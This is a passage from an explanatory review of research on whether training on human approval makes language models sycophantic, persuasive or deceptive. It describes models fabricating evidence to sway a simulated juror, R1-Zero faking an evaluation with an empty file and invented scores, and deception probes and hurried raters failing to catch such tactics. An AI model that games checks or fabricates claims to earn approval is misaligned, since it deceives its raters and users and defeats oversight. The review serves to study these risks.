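In the same measurements, the reward models did not favour agreement on 60–70% of the prompts, and where they favoured correction, selecting for reward made the model less sycophantic. Training can therefore make corrections more common, as it can admissions of ignorance, provided that raters reward them. Shapira and colleagues trace the problem to the reward and derive an adjustment to it. But if agreement is rewarded on prompts involving a user's misconception, that user does not benefit from the model's honesty on other prompts.

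The factor p(1 − p) in the theory is a second reason for reassurance. It is largest when the starting model uses a tactic half the time and close to zero when it almost always or almost never does. A model that knows the capital of Vanuatu and says so whatever the user believes gives training little tendency to agree with mistaken users to amplify. But this is reassuring only if the tactic is very rare. At a base rate of 1%, the factor is already below 0.01, yet a gap of 5β still raises the rate by 59 percentage points. At a base rate of one in a million, the same gap raises it to only 0.015%.

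Firmness in one setting also doesn't guarantee firmness in another. Yao and colleagues found that post-training made models hold their answers to plain multiple-choice questions much more firmly. But when a user replied to a correct answer by naming a different one, several models gave up their most firmly held answers nearly as often as their weakly held ones. From its SFT version onwards, OLMo-2 gave up all of its most firmly held answers.

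Preference training also changed the models studied by Yang and colleagues less than the running example would suggest. It raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, and by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) reported similarly mixed results from an earlier experiment. As reinforcement learning went on, a model's feedback and answers became more sycophantic, but its tendency to repeat users' mistakes showed no clear trend. These results count against the view that preference training must make models more sycophantic. They are compatible with the covariance rule, under which the direction of the change depends on the reward gap and its size depends on both the gap and the base rate.

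The nine comparisons are only an indirect test of reinforcement learning, because the preference stage in these models used methods such as direct preference optimisation, which learns from a fixed set of chosen and rejected answers instead of sampling new ones during training. In OLMo 3, the largest rise in agreement with users' opinions, 11.7 points, came in a later stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Yang and colleagues also note that more advanced models, which had themselves been through preference training, generated much of the SFT data. Some of the flattery that seems to originate in the starting model may therefore come from an earlier model that learned it from its raters.

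## Whether training reaches tactics the starting model never samples

The reassuring reading fails if training can also produce tactics the starting model never samples, but the alarming reading could hold either way. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics and programming, where a program can check every answer and researchers can sample thousands of them.

### Evidence for sharpening

If training gives a model new abilities, the trained model should solve problems that the starting model can't solve in any reasonable number of attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by comparing pass@k before and after training. They started with purely pretrained models for the mathematics problems and instruction-tuned models for the programming and image problems. The trained models did better with one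 attempt per problem, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the starting models caught up and usually overtook them.

One run followed Qwen2.5-7B, a purely pretrained model, as it trained on 2,000 mathematics problems without a KL penalty. These are its results on 821 other problems:

| Training steps | Solved with one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
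| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training nearly tripled the chance of solving a problem on the first attempt, but the share of problems the model could solve within 256 attempts fell by five percentage points. On a separate set of 30 competition problems, the pretrained model solved 23 at least once, while a trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. However, in a stretch of 51 programming problems, the trained model solved one that its starting model had missed.

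With enough attempts, a model might reach the right answer by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the pretrained model's solutions to the hardest grade-school math problems it had solved, and found at least one sound derivation for 24 out of 25. They also found that a model trained on a stronger model's worked solutions solved many more problems than its starting model at every number of attempts they tried. A network of that size could therefore learn to solve more problems, but reinforcement learning had not had that effect. In their view, this is because there are far more possible texts than possible moves in Go, and a random departure from what a pretrained model would write is usually nonsense, which gets no reward.

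Du, Tang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026). They picked 29 grade-school problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a model pretrained with an emphasis on mathematics, got wrong before reinforcement learning, when it took the most likely token at every step, and right afterwards. When they drew 64 answers to each problem from the starting model, it solved all 29 at least once. This is their most striking result, but it is weaker than it looks, because the starting model was right in 23.5% of its attempts when it sampled normally, so these problems were never far out of reach.

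Du and colleagues also examined the internal features of an instruction-tuned model. Early training mostly strengthened features for formatting, such as step breaks and the wrapper that marks the answer for the grader. When they strengthened those features by hand in the starting model, its score under strict grading rose from 5% to 19%, about the same as after training. The model had become better at presenting answers it could already work out. With 2,000 more steps of training, the share of correct answers in any format rose from 30% to 41%, so reasoning also improved, but more slowly than presentation.

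Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released models with their starting models, which had already learned to write out long chains of reasoning. Yang divided each gain into three parts: finishing before the token limit, being right more reliably once finished, and "reach". Reach is what the trained model scores on problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts, minus the reverse. It added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. A starting model can fail eight times on a problem it sometimes solves, so this measure should make discovery look more common than it is. Of 144 physics problems that only the trained models solved, about five (3.5%) held up when Yang resampled the answers or read them.

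### Evidence against a strict limit

The best-known counterexample is ProRL, a method that Liu and colleagues published in 2025. They took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned from a stronger model's reasoning and trained it for much longer than usual on mathematics, logic puzzles and other tasks. They reported that the trained model solved some tasks every time that the starting model had never solved, however many samples they tried.

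Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, retested the released ProRL models with up to 16,384 attempts per problem. With enough attempts, the starting model also solved some problems that had seemed solvable only after training. On a hard puzzle about colouring a network so that no two neighbours match, the trained model succeeded on 96% of first attempts and the starting model on 12%, but both solved every instance within 2,048 attempts. On three other tasks, the trained model kept its lead up to the largest budget tested. Across all the benchmarks, the second version of ProRL solved 48 problems that its starting model did not, but failed on 175 that the starting model solved.

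The 48 problems are evidence against a strict limit, but they don't show that the starting model had no chance of solving them, because "never samples" always means never within some number of attempts. Even 16,384 failures in a row are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate of up to about one in 5,500. At that rate, a training run that draws a million answers to such problems could contain well over a hundred successes.

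*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a way past the limit that needs fewer resources. A model learns nothing from a problem on which every answer fails, because all the answers earn the same reward. Cai and colleagues used 256 attempts per problem to find the limit of a model's ability. They fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 problems near that limit, then returned to reinforcement learning, and repeated the cycle three times. Across five starting models, some purely pretrained and others instruction-tuned, the average share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 points, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by half a point.

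The new methods came from the teacher, and reinforcement learning then made them reliable. Cai and colleagues' result is therefore compatible with the sharpening view, but it gives little support to the reassuring reading. A few dozen examples of an unfamiliar tactic, added between pretraining and reinforcement learning, might be enough to let reinforcement learning reach it.

### How familiar steps form an unfamiliar sequence

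Training can also take a model beyond its usual behaviour without adding any new element. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-4B-Base, a purely pretrained model whose accuracy on 120 competition problems rose from 10% to 19.3% after reinforcement learning. To find the individual choices behind this gain, they let the starting model write the answers but substituted the trained model's token wherever the two models preferred different ones. Replacing about 4% of the tokens recovered 90.5% of the gain. Making the answer begin with "Alright", as the trained model does, recovered 35% on its own.

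Sharpening in the narrow sense, towards the starting model's own most probable answers, did not consistently improve results on these problems, so training did more than make the starting model's most probable choices more frequent. However, "would not make" in the paper's subtitle means that the starting model ranked another token higher, and it may still have sampled the trained model's token some of the time.

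Answers in this experiment averaged about 6,200 tokens, so 4% is roughly 250 borrowed token choices. If the starting model made each of those choices half the time, it would make all 250 about once in 10^75 answers. By itself, this does not show that the behaviour is new, because any particular long text is extremely improbable. Many different texts can solve the same problem, so the relevant figure is the total probability of all the texts that work. If only a few work, that total can be so small that the starting model almost never produces one, even though it often makes each of the individual choices.

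Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States*, illustrate this with a combination lock. The lock has ten positions with two choices at each, and a wrong choice sends the player back to the start. Ten random choices have a 1 in 1,024 chance of opening it. A small network that saw only its past moves had not learned the combination after 800,000 training steps, while a network told its current position learned it within 30,000.

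They also cite a theoretical limit from Foster and colleagues. Let C be the largest factor by which the ideal trained model makes any answer more likely than the starting model does, and let R be the highest possible reward. In the worst case, the number of samples that training needs grows at least as fast as

min{C, exp(R/β)}.

If the ideal model would always use a tactic whose base rate is one in a billion, C is at least a billion. Unless R/β is small, training may then need an impractical number of samples to find the tactic. This is a worst-case limit, so a particular case may be much easier.

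Experiments on whether models learn to combine skills have had conflicting results. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) used Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic, and left out of training every puzzle that needed one pattern of operations or a longer pattern built from it. Qwen2.5-1.5B learned to use the missing patterns anyway. Before training, it could write expressions of that form, but very rarely did so for the puzzles that needed them, even with 512 times the training budget. It had mostly lacked the ability to select them when they were needed. The equivalent with raters would be a model that can already write flattery but hasn't yet learned which raters to use it on.

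By contrast, *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models trained on separate mathematical skills often scored above 69% on each skill but mostly failed when a problem needed two together. The training problems may explain some of the difference. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), a model trained by reinforcement learning on chains of three operations scored 42.6% on unseen chains of four, while one trained on single operations scored 14.8%. In *Composition-RL* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model trained on pairs of linked problems scored 69% on linked triples, compared with 40% without the pairs. If the same holds for manipulation, rewarding whole conversations would teach long sequences of tactics much better than rewarding single replies.

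Suppose a rater has a six-turn conversation about the Pacific with a model and scores it at the end. The model uses only moves that salespeople and swindlers also use. It answers an easy question about Fiji correctly, then admits a trivial mistake, which makes it seem candid. It wrongly names Luganville as the capital of Vanuatu and invents a guidebook quotation to support this. When the rater mentions having read otherwise, the model replies that older sources are out of date, and in the last turn it treats the matter as settled.

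Suppose a deception takes six moves, and the starting model makes each one 10% of the time, given the moves before it. It then completes the deception in one conversation in a million. If only the complete sequence earns a high score, training will rarely have an example to reinforce. But if raters also score each reply, training can reinforce the moves separately. Once each move has a 90% chance, the model completes the deception in 53% of conversations, even though it has learned no new move.

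The multiplication may overstate the barrier. Pretraining text contains complete swindles, and a model that has begun one may continue it, which would make the later moves much more likely than one in ten. In that case the sequence is less novel, but also easier for training to find. Either way, recognising the individual moves may not be enough to protect a rater, because the invented guidebook line is more convincing after an honest answer and a small confession.

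### Exploits in computing tasks

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tests for exploitation with multi-step computing tasks that models can complete honestly or by shortcuts, such as reading answers from a stray file or altering the code that measures success. Thaman compared two models that share an architecture and pretraining. DeepSeek-V3, whose later training centred on supervised fine-tuning, used an exploit in 0.4–0.8% of runs, depending on the type of task. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, did so in 12–16%.

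One task asked for a trained prediction program and a report on its accuracy. R1-Zero read the checking script, found that the script never opened the program, and submitted an empty file with plausible invented scores. This is fabricated evidence, like the guidebook quotation, but it got past a script instead of a person.

Comparing V3 with R1-Zero does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, as Thaman acknowledges, because the two models differ in all of their training after pretraining. V3 is also not R1-Zero's starting model. Both came from the same kind of pretrained model, which Thaman did not test. That model might have used exploits often, with fine-tuning then making V3 use them less, or it might have used them rarely, with reinforcement learning then making R1-Zero use them more. Reasoning models from other companies also tended to use exploits more often than the same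 companies' other models, but the models in those comparisons differ in even more ways.

Even if reinforcement learning caused the whole gap, the rates would not show that it produced tactics the starting model never samples. If V3's overall rate of 0.6% had been the starting point, a reward gap of only 3.3β would be enough to raise it to R1-Zero's 13.9% under the tilt formula. But V3's exploits mainly used leaked answers, while R1-Zero more often skipped required work or tampered with the evaluation. Finding out whether V3 would ever do the same would require running it many more times on the same tasks. A coding exploit covered later, in the discussion of the KL penalty, is closer to the evidence needed because it was absent from a starting model's measured outputs.

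### From mathematics to persuasion

As in mathematics, training on approval can only reinforce answers that the model has produced, so the first tactics to spread will probably be ones it already uses fairly often. But a mathematics checker usually gives every wrong answer the same reward, whereas a reward model will usually score one of eight poor answers slightly higher than the rest. If an answer with slight, clumsy manipulation scores slightly higher, the next batch will contain more manipulation, some of it more skilful. Training could therefore move a long way from the starting model without depending on any single rare sample. That mathematical training fails to find new solutions is only weak evidence that training on approval would fail to find new tactics.

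Pass@k also counts only whether problems are solved, so it would miss a trained model solving a familiar problem in an unfamiliar way. With raters, the method is what matters. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, tracked methods using arithmetic problems with disguised numbers. They fine-tuned an instruction-tuned model to work forwards from the start of a problem, backwards from the end, or either way at random. After reinforcement learning, the model trained on both methods used the right one for each problem and scored at least 95%. Models trained on only one levelled off at about 50–60%, and none of the models developed a new method. This supports the sharpening view more directly than pass@k does, but it comes from a 1.5-billion-parameter model and an artificial task with two known strategies.

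None of these experiments measured how often manipulative tactics appear in large samples before and after training. To measure this, researchers could choose several hundred questions that a model often gets wrong, train the model on human approval, and save copies along the way. They would then draw perhaps 10,000 answers per question from the starting model and from each copy. For each tactic, they would record the share of questions on which it appeared at least once in k answers. If training only sharpened the model, the starting model's share would catch up with the trained model's as k grew. A gap that remained at 10,000 answers would suggest that the model had learned new tactics during training, though the starting model might still produce them in a larger sample.

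The hard part would be recognising the tactics. People can't read millions of answers, so a classifier would have to screen most of them, and its mistakes could easily hide a rare tactic. If a tactic appears once in 10,000 answers and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the rest, there will be about 100 false alarms for each real case. People would need to check the flagged answers and also read some unflagged, high-scoring ones to look for tactics nobody had listed.

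For conversations, the researchers could give the starting model the first few turns of a deception that the trained model carried out, then sample the next turn many times. Repeating this at each turn would show whether the starting model almost never makes one of the moves, or whether each move is common and only the full sequence is rare.

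## Whether human-level persuasion is enough to exploit raters

Suppose training does keep a model to tactics it already samples, so that raters face only human-level persuasion. "Human-level" could mean that the model persuades as well as the average writer in its pretraining text, or as well as the best one. It could also mean that the model draws on every tactic in the text and picks whichever works best on each reader, which few human writers could do.

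Suppose a model can present its wrong answer about Vanuatu's capital in three ways. Stating it flatly fools 25% of raters, inventing a guidebook quotation fools 20%, and complimenting the rater's knowledge of the Pacific fools 15%. The model fools 20% of raters if it picks a tactic at random, and 25% if it has learned which tactic works best and always uses it. If no rater would fall for more than one tactic, a model that picks the right tactic for each rater fools 60%. But if everyone who falls for the quotation or the compliment would also fall for the flat statement, matching tactics to raters still fools only 25%.

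### How selection improves on the average writer

Pretraining gives a model roughly the average writer's skill, and training on reward can make it more skilled without adding any new tactic. If a reward model takes the conversation into account when scoring replies, it can favour a quotation in one conversation and a compliment in another. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) compares generating many replies and sending the most persuasive one to having a team of speechwriters and choosing the best speech.

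The effect builds up over a conversation. If a model writes seven replies, the chance that all of them are among its most persuasive tenth is about one in ten million. If it drafts 12 replies at each turn and sends the most persuasive, the chance rises to about one in ten. This assumes that something can rank the drafts perfectly and that the quality of one turn doesn't affect the next. Each reply is one the model could easily have written anyway, but the whole conversation is far more persuasive than its usual ones.

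### What selection did in the *Levers* experiments

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested this kind of selection as part of three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants came from Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies. They rated their agreement with a statement on one of 707 political issues from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models, and rated their agreement again. The researchers told each model which side to take and gave it one of eight prompts, which suggested approaches such as telling stories, appealing to the person's moral values or presenting facts. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in final opinion between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

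The researchers built a reward model by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations from the first experiment to predict from a partial conversation how persuasive it would be. In the later experiments, a model drafted 12 or 20 replies at each turn and sent the one the reward model predicted would be most persuasive. This is best-of-N sampling, so participants saw only replies that the underlying model had written.

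Selection clearly made two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and 405B, more persuasive. Without it, they moved opinions by 7.3 percentage points on average, and selection added 2.3. The 8B model went from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger model.

Commercial models gained much less. Selection had no detectable effect on GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 in the second experiment. Selection added 0.8 points in the third, which used two versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3. The gain averaged 0.6 points across both experiments, on a baseline of 9.8. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' drafts were more alike, so the reward model had less variation to select from. This fits the covariance rule, because selection can only amplify differences among the answers a model already gives.

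Imitating successful conversations worked less well than selecting replies. Fine-tuning the Llama models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations added only 0.3 points, which could be due to chance. One possible explanation is that some of those conversations succeeded because the participant was easy to persuade rather than because the model argued well.

The results on tailoring are more reassuring. The researchers gave some models the participant's opinions, age, politics and other details, and trained models and reward models on such information. This added 0.4 points on average and never more than one. In terms of the Vanuatu example, people seem to fall for much the same tactics. But every model could already read what the participant wrote during the conversation, so the comparison only shows how little a profile adds to that.

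The prompt to present facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a basic prompt that just told the model to be as persuasive as it could. Appeals to moral values did worse than the basic prompt. Selection by the reward model also increased the number of checkable claims the Llama models made.

Many of those claims were false. A version of GPT-4o with web search checked 466,769 claims, and its accuracy scores agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. It rated 81% of all claims accurate, but accuracy tended to fall where persuasion rose. Selection lowered the share of accurate claims from the Llama models by 2.2 percentage points. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was prompted to present facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other prompts. The most persuasive combinations of model, prompt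 and method moved opinions by 15.9 points, and 30% of their claims were inaccurate, compared with averages of 9.4 points and 16% across all conditions.

The falsehoods themselves don't seem to have persuaded people. When the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. A reward for making many claims can therefore make a model less accurate even if raters don't prefer false claims to true ones.

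### Against expert persuaders

Some of the same researchers then compared AI with unusually persuasive people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report four experiments with 6,923 participants in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In three of them, participants discussed one of ten UK policies by text with either a person or one of six commercial models, without being told which. The researchers prompted the models to argue with information, the approach that had worked best in *Levers*. The human persuaders ranged from members of the public to debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the policies, and the best persuader in each expert group won £1,000.

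| Persuaders | Number | Preparation | Average shift in opinion (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Seven days' notice of the topics | 6.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 87 | Three hours of practice in the tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | Eight hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 |
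| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | Eight more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
| AI | 6 models | A prompt | About 12.9 |

The coaching tool let the debaters practise against the AI, see which of their earlier conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have written in their place. In the experiment that followed, the AI still led by 4.1 points. None of the 275 people tested in the debater experiments beat the AI's average.

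In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6p and Claude increased it by 21.3p.

The AI does not appear to have needed tactics unknown to people. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion across the experiments' groups and conditions. The AI's greater stamina is a less likely explanation, since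 the human persuaders did not become less effective over successive conversations.

This doesn't prove that the number of claims was the cause, because the restriction changed length, speed and number of claims together, and the researchers did not catalogue every tactic the AI used. Coaching led the debaters to make 54% more claims, but their one-point improvement could be due to chance. Even with coaching, they made only about five claims per conversation, far fewer than the AI.

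The result is a problem for the reassuring reading even if every tactic was familiar. People's experience of resisting persuasion in conversation comes from other people, who can't type 37 claims in 15 minutes. The participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Even when limited to human speed, the AI matched coached champions, the best human persuaders in the comparison.

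Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had faded from 12.9 points to 1.9. The decline matters for elections, but it does little to protect ratings, because a company can use a rating for training as soon as the rater submits it.

### From the public to raters

Changing someone's opinion on a policy is different from deceiving a rater. Policy questions often have no correct answer to look up, and participants had no stake in being right. A rater is paid to judge whether an answer is good, may know the usual tricks, and can often consult sources. Two experiments come closer to the rater's situation, although neither tested a deceptive model on trained raters who could check sources.

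In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), participants earned money for correct answers to a ten-question quiz with two options per question. They were not allowed to search the web, and the instructions warned that the person or AI chatting with them might not be helpful. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of questions right. Accuracy fell to 62.4% when human persuaders, who were also paid for success, argued for the wrong answer, and to 55.1% when Claude 3.5 Sonnet did.

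The hurried rater in the Vanuatu case is in a similar position. Misleading such a rater may not take skill, since plain, unhedged statements were usually enough in *Relying on the Unreliable*. Liu and colleagues found signs that part of Claude's advantage came from words of extreme certainty, such as "completely" and "totally". That explanation did not hold in the debater experiments, where the AI used such words less often than people did.

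The quiz-takers also became warier. Claude's success in arguing for wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, while human persuaders' success stayed level. Quiz-takers who confidently kept a correct answer when Claude argued against it followed its advice less often afterwards. Raters might learn to distrust a model in the same way, but this would be harder if they saw unlabelled answers from several models.

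Access to sources helps less than one might expect. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked 475 people to judge whether single sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models were accurate. Participants could research online freely, and they judged 75.1% of sentences correctly, counting "can't confidently assess" as wrong. The errors they were checking for were ordinary model mistakes, not attempts to deceive. The researchers had screened participants for general competence but not for fact-checking skill, so professionals might do better.

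A majority vote on each sentence raised accuracy to only 80.6%. If five raters each had a 75.1% chance of being right on every sentence and made independent errors, their majority vote would be right about 90% of the time. The comparison is rough, because the number of raters varied and they chose among several labels, but it suggests that people tended to misjudge the same sentences. Collecting more ratings would not remove shared errors.

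Checking is also slow. The participants judged about 25 sentences an hour, so checking 37 claims one by one would take nearly an hour and a half, while the typical conversation in the debater experiments took 14 minutes. An AI assistant could speed this up, but Jain and colleagues found that raters relied too heavily on one that displayed its verdict and confidence. Showing raters only search results and quoted evidence avoided the overreliance.

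### How much checking is enough

Raters don't have to catch every deception, because training responds to the difference in reward between answers. Suppose a rater compares two answers, one that correctly and plainly names Port Vila and one that wrongly names Luganville and supports it with an invented quotation. If the rater checks, the correct answer wins. If the rater doesn't check, the false answer wins 80% of the time. The false answer wins most comparisons only if the rater checks fewer than 37.5% of them.

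Under the same assumptions as before (a reward model that matches raters' choices, a β of 0.1 and a base rate of 1%), the result depends heavily on how often raters check. If they check 20% of the time, then by the tilt formula the share of answers with the invented quotation rises from 1% to about 76%. If they check half the time, it falls to about 0.02%. Ordinary care could therefore suppress a human tactic almost completely, even if no rater is hard to fool.

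A human-level limit on persuasion would be most valuable as protection against strings of words that make people approve for reasons nobody understands. Raters know that a quotation can be false and how to look for its source. They would have no similar way to check these strings, so more careful checking might not reduce the reward such a string earns at all.

But a familiar tactic can also discourage checking. An answer that quotes a guidebook looks as though someone has already checked it. If the quotation makes raters check 30% of the time instead of 50%, the false answer wins 56% of comparisons, and the tactic grows to about 10% of answers instead of dying out. An answer with dozens of claims could have a similar effect, because checking them all would be too much work.

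Some answers also give a rater little to check. If a user asks whether to leave a job or how to vote, the rater can verify individual facts but can't look up whether the advice is good. A trained rater is then in much the same position as the participants in the persuasion experiments, and a model limited to human tactics could still earn reward by being persuasive.

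## What happened when models were trained on approval or persuasion

The most direct test of the two readings is to reward a model for being persuasive and count the tactics it uses before and after training. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) did this with 1,221 criminal cases heard at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. One language model plays the prosecutor, which receives a list of the evidence and argues for a conviction over three rounds. A second model plays a juror and gives a probability of guilt after each round. The prosecutor's reward is the total rise in that probability, plus a small bonus for keeping to the required format. Its instructions include "Be honest about what you present", but the reward does not depend on honesty.

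The prosecutors were Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, small open models that already followed instructions. Wei and colleagues trained them on 1,121 of the cases and tested them on the other 100. The harder of the two jurors to persuade, the "stubborn" one, started at a 10% probability of guilt and was instructed to demand overwhelming proof. Before training, Qwen3-4B raised this juror's probability by an average of 49 percentage points. After 100 training steps, it raised it by 86 points, to 96%. Qwen3-8B's average increase grew from 37 points to 86. Over the same 100 steps, fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six.

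In one case, two men were accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. The trained Qwen3-4B told the juror about a handwritten note and surveillance video from a public house. Neither was in the evidence, and the video could not have existed, because every trial in the collection took place in 1913 or earlier.

A human juror would probably not have believed in the video, but the simulated juror was told to trust it. Its prompt said that the prosecutor might leave evidence out but that any evidence it revealed was true. The juror also had no copy of the evidence and heard no defence lawyer. The reassuring reading relies on checks of this kind, and the experiment cannot show that they would fail because it left them out. It shows what training does without them, as in a version of the Vanuatu case where the rater never looks anything up.

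Making the juror more sceptical did not, on its own, reduce fabrication. Qwen3-4B fabricated evidence in 73% of games after training against a neutral juror, which began at 50%, and in nearly all games after training against the stubborn one. A company that told its raters to demand more proof, without giving them the means to check it, might get more fabricated proof.

The same model served as the juror and as the auditor that counted the fabrications. It found the trained prosecutors convincing as a juror, but identified the claims they had made up when it audited them with the evidence list. Although its instructions also differed between the two roles, this suggests that a rater's access to sources can matter more than its ability.

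Doctoral students reviewed the auditor's verdicts on 30 games and agreed with 95% of them. Those games came from untrained models and from models trained with an added penalty for bad tactics, so the review did not cover the games with the most fabrications. The exact number of fabrications after training is therefore less certain than the increase.

### Which tactics paid

Wei and colleagues sorted persuasion into 42 tactics, 11 of which they class as misaligned, such as threats, false promises and misstating the burden of proof. To see which tactics were associated with a high reward, they examined 8,800 games that the two models played under various instructions. Some cases have stronger evidence and some instructions produce better arguments, which would skew a simple comparison of games with and without a tactic. They therefore subtracted the average effect of each case and each set-up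 from both the juror's belief and each tactic's use, then correlated the remainders.

Three misaligned tactics were among those most closely associated with success: distorting real evidence, inventing evidence, and dictating the juror's conclusion. Wei and colleagues call the last of these belief coercion, and an example is announcing that the probability of guilt is now over 90%. The same three tactics grew most during training, as one would expect from the covariance rule.

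Honest tactics such as logical argument and anchoring (setting an early reference point for later judgements) were also associated with larger shifts in belief. The 31 tactics classed as aligned include time pressure and appeals to fear, so not all of them are admirable. Since the reward didn't distinguish between honest and dishonest success, Wei and colleagues conclude that training could favour whatever was easiest to find and exploit.

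The experiments do not test why the tactic was so often fabrication. One possible reason is that a prosecutor has a limited number of true facts to present but can always invent more. In the *Levers* and debater experiments, conversations with more checkable claims tended to be more persuasive. If juries of language models respond in the same way, a prosecutor that has already used every fact in the record would benefit from adding more claims, and it would have to invent them. The correlations can't settle this, because a forceful argument may contain more of every tactic and also be more convincing for other reasons.

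Each fabrication may have increased the reward only slightly. Suppose the number of fabrications per game initially follows a Poisson distribution (the usual model for counts of independent events) with a mean of one, and each fabrication adds the same amount a to the reward. The tilt formula then gives another Poisson distribution, with its mean multiplied by exp(a/β). Raising the mean from one to six requires a to be about 1.8β. Wei and colleagues set β to 0.01, so each fabrication would need to raise the juror's belief by only about 1.8 percentage points. This estimate is rough, since their training algorithm rescales rewards and 100 steps may stop well short of the optimum, but it illustrates how a small advantage can make a common tactic much more frequent.

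The fabrication also spread to other roles. Wei and colleagues tested the trained prosecutors, without further training, as a seller persuading someone to view a house and as a nutritionist advising a tired patient. Both models fabricated substantially more than they had before the prosecutor training, and Qwen3-8B's count of fabrications more than doubled. The persona account predicts this kind of spread, which is a problem for any developer who hopes to confine the effects of persuasion training to courtroom games.

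### Whether the model knew it was inventing

A prosecutor can state a falsehood knowingly or because it has lost track of the evidence. To tell these apart, Wei and colleagues collected 100 fabricated claims from each model at each of three stages: before training, after 50 steps and after 100. They then asked the model at each stage whether each claim about the case was true. In one version, the model saw the case and the evidence and answered a plain question. In the other, they returned it to the middle of the trial, where the judge interrupted to demand a truthful answer for the record.

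For any given set of claims, the models became worse at recognising fabrications as training went on, and they made more mistakes in the courtroom version of the question than in the plain one. Wei and colleagues take this as a sign that some of the fabrication is hallucination rather than deliberate deceit. The courtroom errors are ambiguous, because a model that has learned to win by any means might also lie to the judge. The growing errors on the plain question are harder to explain as lying.

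If a model doesn't internally represent a claim as false, a probe for deception may find nothing. Wen and colleagues had a similar problem in 2024. MacDiarmid and colleagues had used a probing method to detect, almost perfectly, faulty programs from a model deliberately trained to write them. Wen and colleagues' adapted probe also worked well on that model, but it did little better than guessing on faulty programs from a model trained for approval. On the reassuring reading, familiar tactics should produce familiar patterns inside a model. These results suggest that a model may fabricate a quotation, which is a familiar tactic, without showing the internal patterns associated with lying.

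The test also favours the reassuring reading in one respect, because the fabrications from late in training were easier to recognise than the early ones. Training had made the prosecutors invent much more, but not more plausibly. They had little reason to be subtle, since the simulated juror had to take evidence on trust.

### How much skill the training added

Training a model to persuade does not always produce gains as large as those in the courtroom. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small instruction-tuned model, to move a simulated listener's opinion on controversial claims. The reward depended on the listener's final position on a seven-point scale from strong opposition to strong support. In three-round conversations, the model moved the listener by an average of 0.21 points before training and 0.38 after.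 In single-round conversations, it hardly moved the listener either before or after training.

The trained model had nearly caught up with untrained Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters, which moved the same listener by 0.42 and 0.44 points. It was still far behind DeepSeek-R1, a frontier model at the time, which moved the listener by 1.27 points without any training in this game. Most of the difference in persuasive skill came from whatever had made R1 a stronger model. This fits the sharpening view, because training has little to select from in the outputs of a three-billion-parameter model. On that view, a modest gain for a small model is also no reassurance about a large one, whose arguments are already much better before any selection.

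Changing the listener affected opinion shifts more than training did. When Cheng and You replaced the original listener, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with Mistral-7B, even the untrained model moved opinions by 1.34 points. Training raised this to between 1.58 and 1.67, depending on the algorithm, although the model had not been trained with Mistral. Because the gains carried over to a new listener, they are unlikely to come purely from quirks of the original one, but they could still come from weaknesses that language models share with one another and not with people.

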